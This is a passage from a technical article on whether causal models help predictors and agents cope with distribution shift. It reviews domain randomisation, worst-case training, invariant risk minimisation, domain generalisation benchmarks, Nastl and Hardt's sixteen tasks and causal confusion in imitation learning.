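The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely environment where another is. Every policy is therefore optimal in the same share of environments, so learning which one is optimal provides as much information as a policy of this kind can hold.

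With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides only about 46 bits of information, but the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Recording one binary digit of each would take 1,900 bits. An agent that is perfect at one task can therefore leave almost all of its environment's dynamics undetermined. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy would reveal.

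## What training across varied environments teaches

The recovery theorems describe agents that already perform well. None of them shows that training will produce such an agent, as Richens and Everitt acknowledge about their own result. Agents that maximise reward across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model, but they can't learn one that their training data and built-in assumptions don't determine.

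### When the data fit two models

The motor controller's original data, for example, did not determine whether overheating causes the alarm or the alarm causes overheating. Once somebody disconnects the alarm, skipping inspections has a regret of 0.20 per minute if overheating is the cause. If the alarm is the cause, the motor then overheats in only about 4% of minutes, and inspecting has a regret of 0.06 per minute.

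A learning algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it has to produce the same controller. If a and b are the regrets of the two wrong decisions, the lowest regret it can guarantee is

$$\delta=\frac{ab}{a+b}$$

which here is about 0.045. The controller achieves this by inspecting in 77% of minutes, chosen at random. More data of the same kind can't improve this guarantee, but a correct built-in assumption, such as that alarms don't heat motors, would.

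Training in more environments helps an agent choose between competing models only if the models make different predictions about those environments. Twenty minutes of training with the alarm disconnected would almost settle which model is right, because one model predicts that the motor would overheat in about six of those minutes and the other predicts about one. Repainting the motor between training runs would not help, since both models predict that the colour makes no difference.

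### Averaging over random environments

Engineers who train robots in simulation often use domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for physical parameters ξ, such as mass, friction and sensor delay, from a distribution ρ. As *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training then maximises the average return over these draws:

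$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\;\Big|\;\pi,\xi\Big]\Big]$$

Policies that rely on a particular value of ξ do badly under this objective. For example, a robot that expects a certain push to move a box by ten centimetres will fail in episodes with more friction. But policies can still rely on anything that holds in every episode, including the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated gears never slip, the robot has no reason to learn how to handle real gears that do.

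Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, make this limit precise by showing that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding a state-dependent torque to each of the robot's joints. Domain randomisation can therefore prepare a robot for reality only if the simulator can produce the torques that account for the difference between the two, and simplified motor models can't reproduce some kinds of friction. Cha and colleagues instead generate the extra torques with a small neural network whose weights they redraw at random for each episode. They report that this made a 100 kg humanoid robot's walking more robust to conditions it had not met in training.

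A test in the training simulator may not show any benefit from randomisation. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), one policy trained without any randomisation or noise. On one level of the simulated course, its survival rate was 95%, compared with 91% and 94% for two policies that trained with randomisation. When it ran on the physical robot, the robot vibrated strongly and fell over at once. The simulated figures don't measure how much randomisation lowers survival, because the researchers also switched off the noise when they tested the policy that had trained without it.

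The blood test example shows how training across varied environments can increase a predictor's error when the machine has not changed. If training draws the shift k in the machine's readings uniformly between −3 and 3, the fixed linear predictor with the lowest average error gives the test a weight of 0.2, and its error with an unchanged machine is 0.68 instead of 0.50. If training draws k between −10 and 10, the weight falls to 0.03 and the error with an unchanged machine rises to 0.94, almost as high as the causal predictor's.

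Robots can become overcautious in the same way. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe in all of them, even on a robot that matches the original design. Implausible combinations of parameters can also teach the policy to ignore regularities it could have used. The book recommends measuring the real robot first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

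The best range of randomisation is hard to predict. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with five levels of randomisation, from none to extensive. They then tested the policies close to the original dynamics and further away. All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, but the effect depended on the task, the algorithm, the range and the test conditions. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it, while the other two learn a policy without planning. TD-MPC2 had no consistent advantage, so an explicit world model did not by itself make an agent benefit more from varied training.

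### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average with a minimum. For sequential tasks, the designer starts with a nominal model P₀ and considers every environment whose next-state probabilities lie within a distance ε of it. In the form given by *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(\epsilon)}J(\pi,P),\qquad \mathcal{P}(\epsilon)=\{P:\;D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\epsilon\ \text{for all }s,a\}$$

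where J is the expected return and D measures how far apart two distributions are. Here ε is the largest model error that the policy should withstand. The data need not vary at all, because the optimisation itself searches for the most harmful environment.

The set 𝒫(ε) includes errors that no single physical change could produce, because it lets the error differ for every state and action. For example, it includes a floor that is slippery exactly where the robot turns and has good grip everywhere else. A causal model with one friction variable would rule that floor out. Without such a model, the policy gives up performance to guard against errors that may never occur together.

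*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) compares a robust controller with one that knows the true distribution of the uncertain quantities. Both controllers steer a linear system while trying to keep a quadratic cost low. The robust controller's extra cost grows at most linearly with the size of the set of distributions it protects against while that set is small, and at most quadratically once the set is larger.

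These are upper limits, and the actual loss in performance can be much smaller. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) tested robust policies on ten random problems for each size of the set. The policies performed nearly as well as the standard ones under nominal conditions, though these problems had only two dimensions and two time steps.

Training for average performance across environments may need less data than training for the worst case. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that domain randomisation with a suitable distribution reaches the best possible rate of improvement as data accumulate, the same rate as a controller that treats its estimated model as exact. The guarantee for robust control is weaker, and the paper conjectures that this reflects a real difference in performance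 caused by excessive caution.

A designer can also minimise the highest error over a list of training environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that under mild conditions the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the errors in those environments, so for linear regression it minimises that average. Worst-case training of this kind changes how much each environment counts, but it does not penalise reliance on a correlation that is useful in all of them.

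Their example has the same causal graph as the blood test, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. The noise in Z always has variance 1. X and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Worst-case training produces a predictor that gives Z a weight of 20/21 and has an error of at most 0.95 in training. If both variances fall to 0.1, its error is still 0.91, whereas a predictor that uses only X has an error of 0.1. If somebody fixes Z at a million, the worst-case predictor fails completely.

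### Looking for a relation that stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, tries to find the stable relation instead. Arjovsky and colleagues divide a predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a final classifier w. Let R^e be the average error in environment e. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every }e$$

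IRM's constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every training environment, given the features. In the example, the best coefficient on Z is 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in the other, so a predictor that uses both inputs breaks the constraint. A predictor that uses X alone meets it, because the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. IRM therefore needs environments across which the unstable relation varies, and labels identifying each example's environment.

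Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The penalty is positive if scaling the predictor's output slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. In the test environment, colour matched the label in only 10% of images.

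| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM lost about 17 percentage points in the original environments and gained about 50 in the new one. The loss in an original environment can be far larger, as in the X, Y, Z example, where using only X raises the error from 0.95 to 20 in the noisier training environment. Even when IRM succeeds, it produces only a predictor that uses stable features, not a causal model that an agent could use to correct for a known shift.

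IRM also often fails to find the stable features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which some features always have the same relation to the label, while d_e "environmental" features have a different one in each environment. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the optimal invariant predictor only if the number of training environments E satisfies

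$$E>d_e$$

With fewer environments, a combination of environmental features can look stable by coincidence. For example, a classifier might use two background features, greenness and brightness, to help separate pictures of cows from pictures of camels. In one country, cow pictures average 3 for greenness and 1 for brightness. In another, they average 1 and 3. Camel pictures average the negatives of these values, and the random variation is the same everywhere. Each feature's average changes between countries, but the sum of the two averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both. A classifier that uses the sum satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than one that ignores the background. In a third country, where cows average −2 on both features, their sum averages −4, which the classifier has learned to associate with camels.

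Training on data from another country, where cows average 1 on both features, would fix this because the sum would average 2 there, so its relation to the label would no longer be constant. Each new environment generally rules out one such coincidence. Real photographs may have hundreds of environmental features, so the theorem requires far more environments than most datasets contain. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in practice, but their experiments used simple synthetic tasks.

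Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even many training environments may not help when the data are a nonlinear function of the features. They construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs near the training data and switches to the ordinary predictor everywhere else. The switch barely raises the penalty because it affects an exponentially small share of the training data, which can be less than one in ten trillion with 1,000 environmental features. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, the predictor uses the environmental features on almost every input. If their correlation with the label has reversed strongly enough, it is nearly always wrong.

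This proves that IRM's objective can't exclude such a predictor, but not that training will find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that even without this construction, the practical linear form of IRM can miss the natural invariance on very simple tasks and do worse than ordinary training. This can happen even with unlimited data, and random variation in a finite sample makes it worse.

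### Adapting to the current environment

Domain randomisation, worst-case training and IRM can all produce a policy that responds to the same input in the same way in every environment. An agent with memory can do better by working out what has changed, provided the environment stays the same for long enough. In the blood test example, one could keep the same objective and still train on random values of k, but hold each value fixed for a run of patients and let the agent remember their results. The policy with the lowest average error would then use earlier patients' results to estimate k.

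The table compares the options when k is between −3 and 3. The adaptive predictor estimates k from the average of Z − X over ten earlier patients.

| Predictor | Error with no shift | Average error over all shifts | Error at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the old machine | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Domain randomisation, no memory | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Worst-case training, no memory | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
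| Causal predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive, after ten patients | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Causal model, k known | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Three earlier patients are enough for the adaptive predictor to beat both cautious ones at every shift in the range. Its regret keeps falling as it sees more patients, and it is the only one of the three that can approach the best policy for each shift. The cautious predictors' regret stays the same however long they operate.

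Cha and colleagues' humanoid robot has a memory of this kind. The robot's sensor readings go into a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. During training, the network learns to reconstruct quantities that the simulator provides but the robot can't measure accurately, such as its true speed and whether its feet are touching the ground.

An agent may fail before it has time to adapt. If a robot can only discover that a floor is icy by stepping on it, it may fall before it adapts, so a cautious first step is still useful. The inferences an agent learns also depend on what varied in training. If only the blood test machine ever changed, the best policy is to attribute every unexpected rise in the results to the machine, even when a more severe strain caused it. Training on both kinds of change would teach the agent that a rise is ambiguous, but it would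 still need further evidence to tell the causes apart.

### Learning to experiment from records

An agent that can experiment can gather that evidence itself, and it may not need to practise experimenting first. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert's recorded actions. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn. It was then told to maximise one variable and chose the best intervention.

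Lampinen and colleagues removed from the training data every graph in which D affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, D was the best variable to intervene on to increase E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. The agent therefore had not just memorised which variables usually affect which.

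The result is possible because the order of experiments is easy to copy, and the experiments reveal the new graph. The agent then has the information it needs to choose well, if it has learned how to use it. In a second experiment with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to intervene on exactly those five, even for combinations absent from the training data.

This is consistent with the limits on learning from observation, because although the agent never acted during training, its records contained the expert's interventions and their results. During the test, the agent had to intervene itself because watching the variables was not enough. It had learned from the records a method for finding the causes in a new environment, which no single causal model would have given it. How well the method worked depended on the variety of graphs in the training data.

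Explanations can supply information that the actions leave out. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in a more complex environment, using data in which several features always occurred together, so more than one rule fitted the correct choice. Agents could generalise correctly from these data when their training included explanations in ordinary language. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, also generalised experimental strategies to new cases when its prompt included a few examples with explanations and reasoning.

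### A reward for correct causal beliefs

A more direct approach is to train an agent on the accuracy of its causal predictions as well as its results. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) defines "epistemic regret" as the divergence between the outcomes an agent's causal model predicts after an intervention and those that occur. Unlike ordinary regret, it can be positive even when the agent makes the best decision. The paper proposes adding it to the usual training loss.

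The method provably can identify a hidden common cause of X and Y when a learner that receives only rewards based on X and Y may wrongly conclude that X causes Y. But the method has more informative data than that learner, because it also records what happens to Y after interventions on X. An ordinary learner that set X itself and recorded the results could also identify the common cause.

The evidence that the method improves decisions comes from one simulation built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Over 500 episodes, total regret was about 9 with the new method and 349 with outcome rewards alone. In their language-model experiments, Chang and Geng gave existing models written criticism of their reasoning about causal questions, without training them on the objective. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 58.7% of its mistakes after causal criticism and 52.8% after equally detailed criticism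 without causal terms. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 69.9% and 74.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. These experiments test whether criticism helps a model revise its answers, not whether training on epistemic regret would give an agent a causal model or reduce its regret after a real shift.

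## Tests on prediction tasks under real shifts

In most tests so far, predictors trained in the ordinary way on every available input have done at least as well as predictors that rely on causal mechanisms when tested in a new hospital, a later year or a different population. Causal predictors should do better if those mechanisms stay the same while other things change, so how much the results count against causal prediction depends on what changed between the training data and the test data.

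### Image benchmarks

By 2020, many researchers had published methods for predicting in new domains, where a domain is one source of data, such as a hospital or a camera. Their results were hard to compare because they had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed called DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing a model. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, minimising the average error over the pooled training data, it matched the state of the art on all the datasets. Invariant risk minimisation was among the methods that did not consistently beat it.

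One of the datasets consists of handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees, with each angle as a separate domain. The published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) compares ordinary training with the strongest earlier competitor. Ordinary training reached 95.9% accuracy on upright digits and 98.9% on those rotated by 15 degrees, while the competitor reached 95.3% and 98.7%. These differences of 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points are tiny, and accuracies this high left little room for a better method to improve.

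Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. Most methods have a tuning constant, such as the size of the penalty in invariant risk minimisation. Choosing it with validation data from the training domains favours a small penalty, because misleading correlations still improve predictions there. Validation data from the test domain would give a better choice, but using them gives the method information about a domain that is supposed to be unseen.

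Pretraining can leak information in a similar way. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task doesn't specify whether a network may start from weights trained on other data. If the network has already learned from photographs like those in the test domain, the training method under test may contribute little to a high score.

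The kind of shift matters more for the causal question. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, in which the test domain contains new kinds of input, from correlation shift, in which a feature's relation to the label changes. Rotation is a diversity shift, because a tilted 7 looks unusual but no feature that indicated a 7 in training now indicates a 4. The coloured digits used to test invariant risk minimisation have a correlation shift, because colour usually matches the label in training but rarely does in the test. According to *OoD Bench*, most earlier work had used datasets dominated by diversity shift, which have few misleading correlations for a method to discard.

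Averages over domains can hide the difference. A classifier that uses only colour would average 60% accuracy over the two training domains and the test domain, despite being wrong 90% of the time in the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) proposes a training method based on causal structure. On real datasets, the method's average accuracy was about as good as other leading methods', but its accuracy in the worst domain was higher than all of theirs.

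Some methods fail because the features they learn are invariant across the training domains but not in the new one. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) broke down the error into parts and found this problem in many algorithms. A poor score for such an algorithm doesn't show that truly invariant features would have done badly.

### Sixteen tasks about people

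Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by deciding for themselves which inputs were causes. They used 16 yes/no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The inputs have ordinary meanings, such as age or occupation, so Nastl and Hardt could consult medical and social research about which ones affect the target.

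They called an input causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" inputs adds those that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Inputs that are almost certainly effects of the target are anti-causal. For diabetes, the causal inputs are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

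The table shows eight of the tasks. The last column gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, of a predictor that predicts the same answer for everyone.

| Task | Training domain | Test domain | Inputs: all / arguably causal / causal | Fall for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other racial groups | 25 / 17 / 4 | 4.7 |
| Hypertension | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 18 / 14 / 5 | 1.4 |
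| Death in hospital | Other insurance or none | Medicare | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 | 3.9 |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | Over 47 hours | 40 / 39 / 5 | 6.4 |
| College completion | Some types of college | Other types | 118 / 34 / 11 | 18.4 |
| Correct answer in an online exercise | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 / 13 / 9 | 13.2 |
| Household income relative to poverty line | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 / 43 / 15 | 21.6 |
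| Health care use | Public insurance | Private insurance | 218 / 129 / 20 | −4.0 |

For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. They tuned each on data from the training domain and tested it in both domains. The main results are based on about 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both domains, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs came second, and those with only the causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

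The size of the advantage varied widely. In Nastl and Hardt's plots for diabetes, accuracy runs from roughly 87.2% to 87.8% in the training domain and from 82.5% to 83.5% in the test domain, so the choice of inputs made a difference of about one percentage point. For predicting whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000, accuracy runs from roughly 70% to 80% in training and from 60% to 80% in the test. The causal inputs for income are only age, sex, race and place of birth. Occupation, education and working hours count as only arguably causal, because people with money from other sources may choose different jobs.

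Nastl and Hardt also compared how far accuracy fell between the domains. In seven tasks, it fell significantly less with all the inputs than with only the causal ones. The causal inputs had the smaller drop only in the task of predicting death in hospital, and they did so because the model predicted the most common outcome for everyone. In 15 tasks, the drop with all the inputs was indistinguishable from the drop with the arguably causal ones.

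This fall in accuracy is not regret. A program that tells everybody they don't have diabetes loses 4.7 points in the test domain because diabetes is more common there. Comparing predictors within the test domain is more informative, because the best achievable accuracy there is the same for all of them. If one predictor is three points less accurate than another, its regret is three points higher. In every task, the causal predictors had at least as much regret as the predictors that used all the inputs, up to the margin of error.

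Almost no set of inputs that Nastl and Hardt tried beat using all of them, which helps answer the objection that they chose the wrong causes. They removed inputs from the causal set one at a time, added inputs to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks. The results also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight and so doesn't reward a model for always predicting the more common one.

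These checks can't add causes that nobody recorded. The worst-case guarantee for a causal predictor requires all the target's direct causes, and four facts about a person don't cover nearly all the causes of diabetes. The arguably causal set is a better approximation, although it may include some effects. Comparing that set with all the inputs is therefore the fairer test of the theory, and in that comparison the advantage of using all the inputs was smaller.

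In the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the hand-picked, arguably causal inputs. Algorithms for finding causes usually found none. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks, while one classic algorithm did so in four of 14 and another in one of 14. One of these classic algorithms listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, and weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but Nastl and Hardt class both as effects. In a preliminary trial on 1,000 people, another method listed being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

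### Why the other inputs helped

Five tasks had anti-causal inputs, which are effects of the target. Models that used only these inputs did no better than a constant answer in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain. But adding these inputs to the causal ones raised test accuracy in all five tasks.

Some inputs that are neither causes nor effects of the target also improved predictions. Removing marital status or employer health insurance worsened predictions of income, as did removing opinions on abortion or gun control for predictions of voting. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such answers identify social groups that exist in every region. If a group's relation to the target is stable, an input that identifies the group can predict the target reliably without causing it.

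The effects of real causes can change from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. Such a change breaks the assumption that the target's own mechanism stays fixed. In the blood test example, when the shift acted on the disease itself, the regression beat the causal predictor at every size of shift.

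For the online exercises, removing the input that records which skill a question tests, such as rounding, improved predictions in the test schools, where the mix of skills differed greatly from that in the training schools. This was the only task in which dropping inputs clearly helped. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so a causal predictor would have kept it.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) uses such cases to reply to Nastl and Hardt, who chose their causal inputs without checking whether each had a stable relation to the target. Several of these inputs did not, while some of the non-causal ones did, so predictors that used all the inputs unsurprisingly did better. On this reading, the experiments show that the assumptions of causal generalisation fail on these datasets, not that causal predictors do worse when the assumptions hold.

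Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They write that their findings don't contradict the theory but cast doubt on how often its assumptions are true. The reply therefore changes the interpretation of the result more than what it means in practice. Someone with a new table of data usually can't check in advance which relations will be stable in a place with no data yet, and the rule "use the causes" was supposed to make this check unnecessary.

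They also offer a simple explanation for why ordinary training worked. If the domains differ only in the proportions of people with each set of recorded inputs, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others. This condition fails if, for example, diabetes becomes more common among people with identical records, because the best prediction for those people can change. When the condition holds, a near-optimal model that uses all the inputs has almost no regret after the shift, and leaving inputs out can only make it worse.

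In their simulations, they generated data from a causal graph, trained models on 1,000 cases, and then shifted the causes, the effects, the target or a hidden common cause by amounts from 0 to 10. Using all the inputs worked best, and the ranking reversed only when the shift was large and acted only on the target's effects. The blood test has the same pattern, with the break-even point at k² = 2.

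### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

The benchmarks may lack shifts of this kind. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular datasets can't show the benefit of ignoring misleading correlations, because those correlations don't change in a way that hurts the models that use them. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well in the test domain.

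A test hospital whose blood test machine reads 1 too high would be a misspecified benchmark in this sense, because the regression still beats the causal predictor there. If the machine read 3 too high, the hospital would be a suitable benchmark.

Salaudeen and colleagues examine how models' accuracy in the training domain relates to their accuracy in the test domain, in order to detect misspecification without knowing the causes. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate in the test domain, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The researchers prove that a benchmark suitable for testing reliance on misleading correlations should not show this pattern strongly.

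The blood test example shows why. The table gives the errors of four predictors that split their weight differently between the test and exposure.

| Weight on blood test | Error in training hospital | Error if machine reads 0.5 too high | Error if machine reads 3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.75 |

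After the small shift, the four predictors rank in the same order as in training, so choosing the one that was most accurate in training is the right policy. After the large shift, the predictor that was best in training is the worst.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that most state-of-the-art benchmarks show accuracy on the line. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says they examined image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two collections of datasets with shifts. They also found misleading correlations in Civil Comments, a set of about two million public comments from news sites, so the problem isn't confined to images. They recommend choosing benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line and not averaging results across datasets.

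The article also describes the kind of failure that a suitable benchmark should reveal. A program learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted because of the diagnosis. A program that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Accuracy on the line doesn't prove that a shift is harmless, because the pattern also depends on which models one compares. Suppose ten models all give the blood test a weight of 0.5 and differ only in how much random error remains from training. The model that does best in the training hospital would also do best after a shift of 3, even though all ten would do badly. The pattern is convincing evidence of a harmless shift only if the models differ in how much they rely on the misleading correlation.

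The definition of misspecification also limits what the argument can establish. If a benchmark is suitable only when models that use every correlation do badly, no suitable benchmark can show that using every correlation was the right choice. Such a benchmark can still show that a particular method fails to find the stable features. But researchers can't learn how often real shifts reverse a correlation by discarding the datasets in which it doesn't reverse. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods, who would have to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

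The size of the shifts in Nastl and Hardt's tasks is hard to judge. One of their measures tracks how much the relation between inputs and target changes. It is 0.04 for hypertension and over 13 million for unemployment. Yet accuracy in the unemployment task fell by only one or two percentage points, so a high value doesn't imply a harmful shift.

### Reversals inside a single test set

Average accuracy over a test set can hide a harmful shift in part of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A is right 90% of the time in training and model B 80%. On one half of the test images A scores 85% and B 70%, while on the other half A scores 50% and B 60%. Over the whole test set, A leads by 67.5% to 65%. The model that was more accurate in training is therefore less accurate on half the test images, even though, judging by the overall scores, its advantage carries over.

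Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a method called OODSelect to search widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher training accuracy tended to have lower test accuracy. They found such groups, some of which made up more than half of the standard test set.

OODSelect looks for exactly this pattern, so it is not surprising that it finds some examples. The size of the groups is better evidence, as are the recognisable features shared by the images in them. The result makes good average scores weaker evidence that harmful correlations are absent. It doesn't show that a causal predictor would have done better on those groups, because the method compares existing models and doesn't identify causes.

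Even when a correlation reverses, methods designed to find stable relations may not outperform ordinary training. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often does better on realistic benchmarks. The available training domains usually don't determine which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict poorly in the domain where the model is used.

### Predictors that nobody tells about the shift

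All these tests compare sets of inputs or training methods. In the diabetes task, an agent with a causal model could use high blood pressure as evidence, as the predictor with all the inputs does. It could also correct for a new blood pressure drug if it were told about one. None of the 16 tasks gives the predictor a description of what has changed, so none measures what a causal model adds.

The results neither support nor contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, which covers only agents with low regret after every known intervention in a large set. Each of these tasks has a single shift that affects many variables at once. A predictor can do well in one new population by luck, or because little of importance has changed, without meeting the theorem's conditions.

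Nastl and Hardt point to two medical problems where causal knowledge might matter more. In the first, which involves change over time, a research group trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, models trained on the raw records became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate if experts had grouped their inputs into clinical concepts, for example by putting all the different measurements of one bodily quantity together. Nastl and Hardt count this as support for causal modelling only if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships, which the test didn't establish.

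In the other problem, researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A program that sent them home because of their low death rate would remove the treatment that had kept it low.

Restricting the inputs to causes would not fix this, since asthma is a cause of the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A causal predictor that uses asthma but not the treatment still learns 5%. A causal model that includes the treatment can represent the right question, which is what happens after do(care = home). But if every asthmatic patient in the records went to intensive care, the model needs the 20% figure from another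 source.

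## Tests on agents and sequence models

An agent's mistakes affect what it sees next, unlike those of a model that makes predictions about a series of patients. An agent can therefore face a distribution shift even when the environment's mechanisms have not changed, because the agent, rather than whoever produced its training data, is now choosing the actions.

### Imitating the wrong cue

In imitation learning, an agent learns to reproduce an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on, even though braking causes the light to come on.

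Suppose the driver brakes for ten consecutive time steps in every hundred, and the light shows what the driver did one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only when braking starts and just after it ends, so it matches the driver 98% of the time. But a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated control tasks by adding the previous action to an agent's observations. A second agent had the same network and recordings but did not see the previous action. Both predicted the expert's actions in new recordings almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the agent that saw the previous action either needed many more recordings to earn the same reward as the other agent or never earned it. In the Atari game Pong, it predicted the expert better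 than the other agent but played worse.

They also cite an earlier experiment by another group, in which networks learned to drive in a realistic video game:

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Both networks drove in the same environment, so its difficulty doesn't explain the differences between them. The table shows how much worse the extra information made the driving, but it doesn't show either network's regret because it has no figures for the best possible driver. In the control tasks, de Haan and colleagues plot each agent's reward next to the expert's, and the gap between the two is a good approximation of regret if the expert is close to optimal.

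Their solution is to train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the environment and keep those that get the highest reward. In two of the tasks, this found the right inputs within tens of attempts. The resulting network predicts the expert's action from its causes, but it does not model cause and effect on the road. The method also requires inputs that keep the misleading cue separate from everything else. When the researchers mixed the inputs together in a task of driving a car up a hill, the reward fell from −137 to −145.

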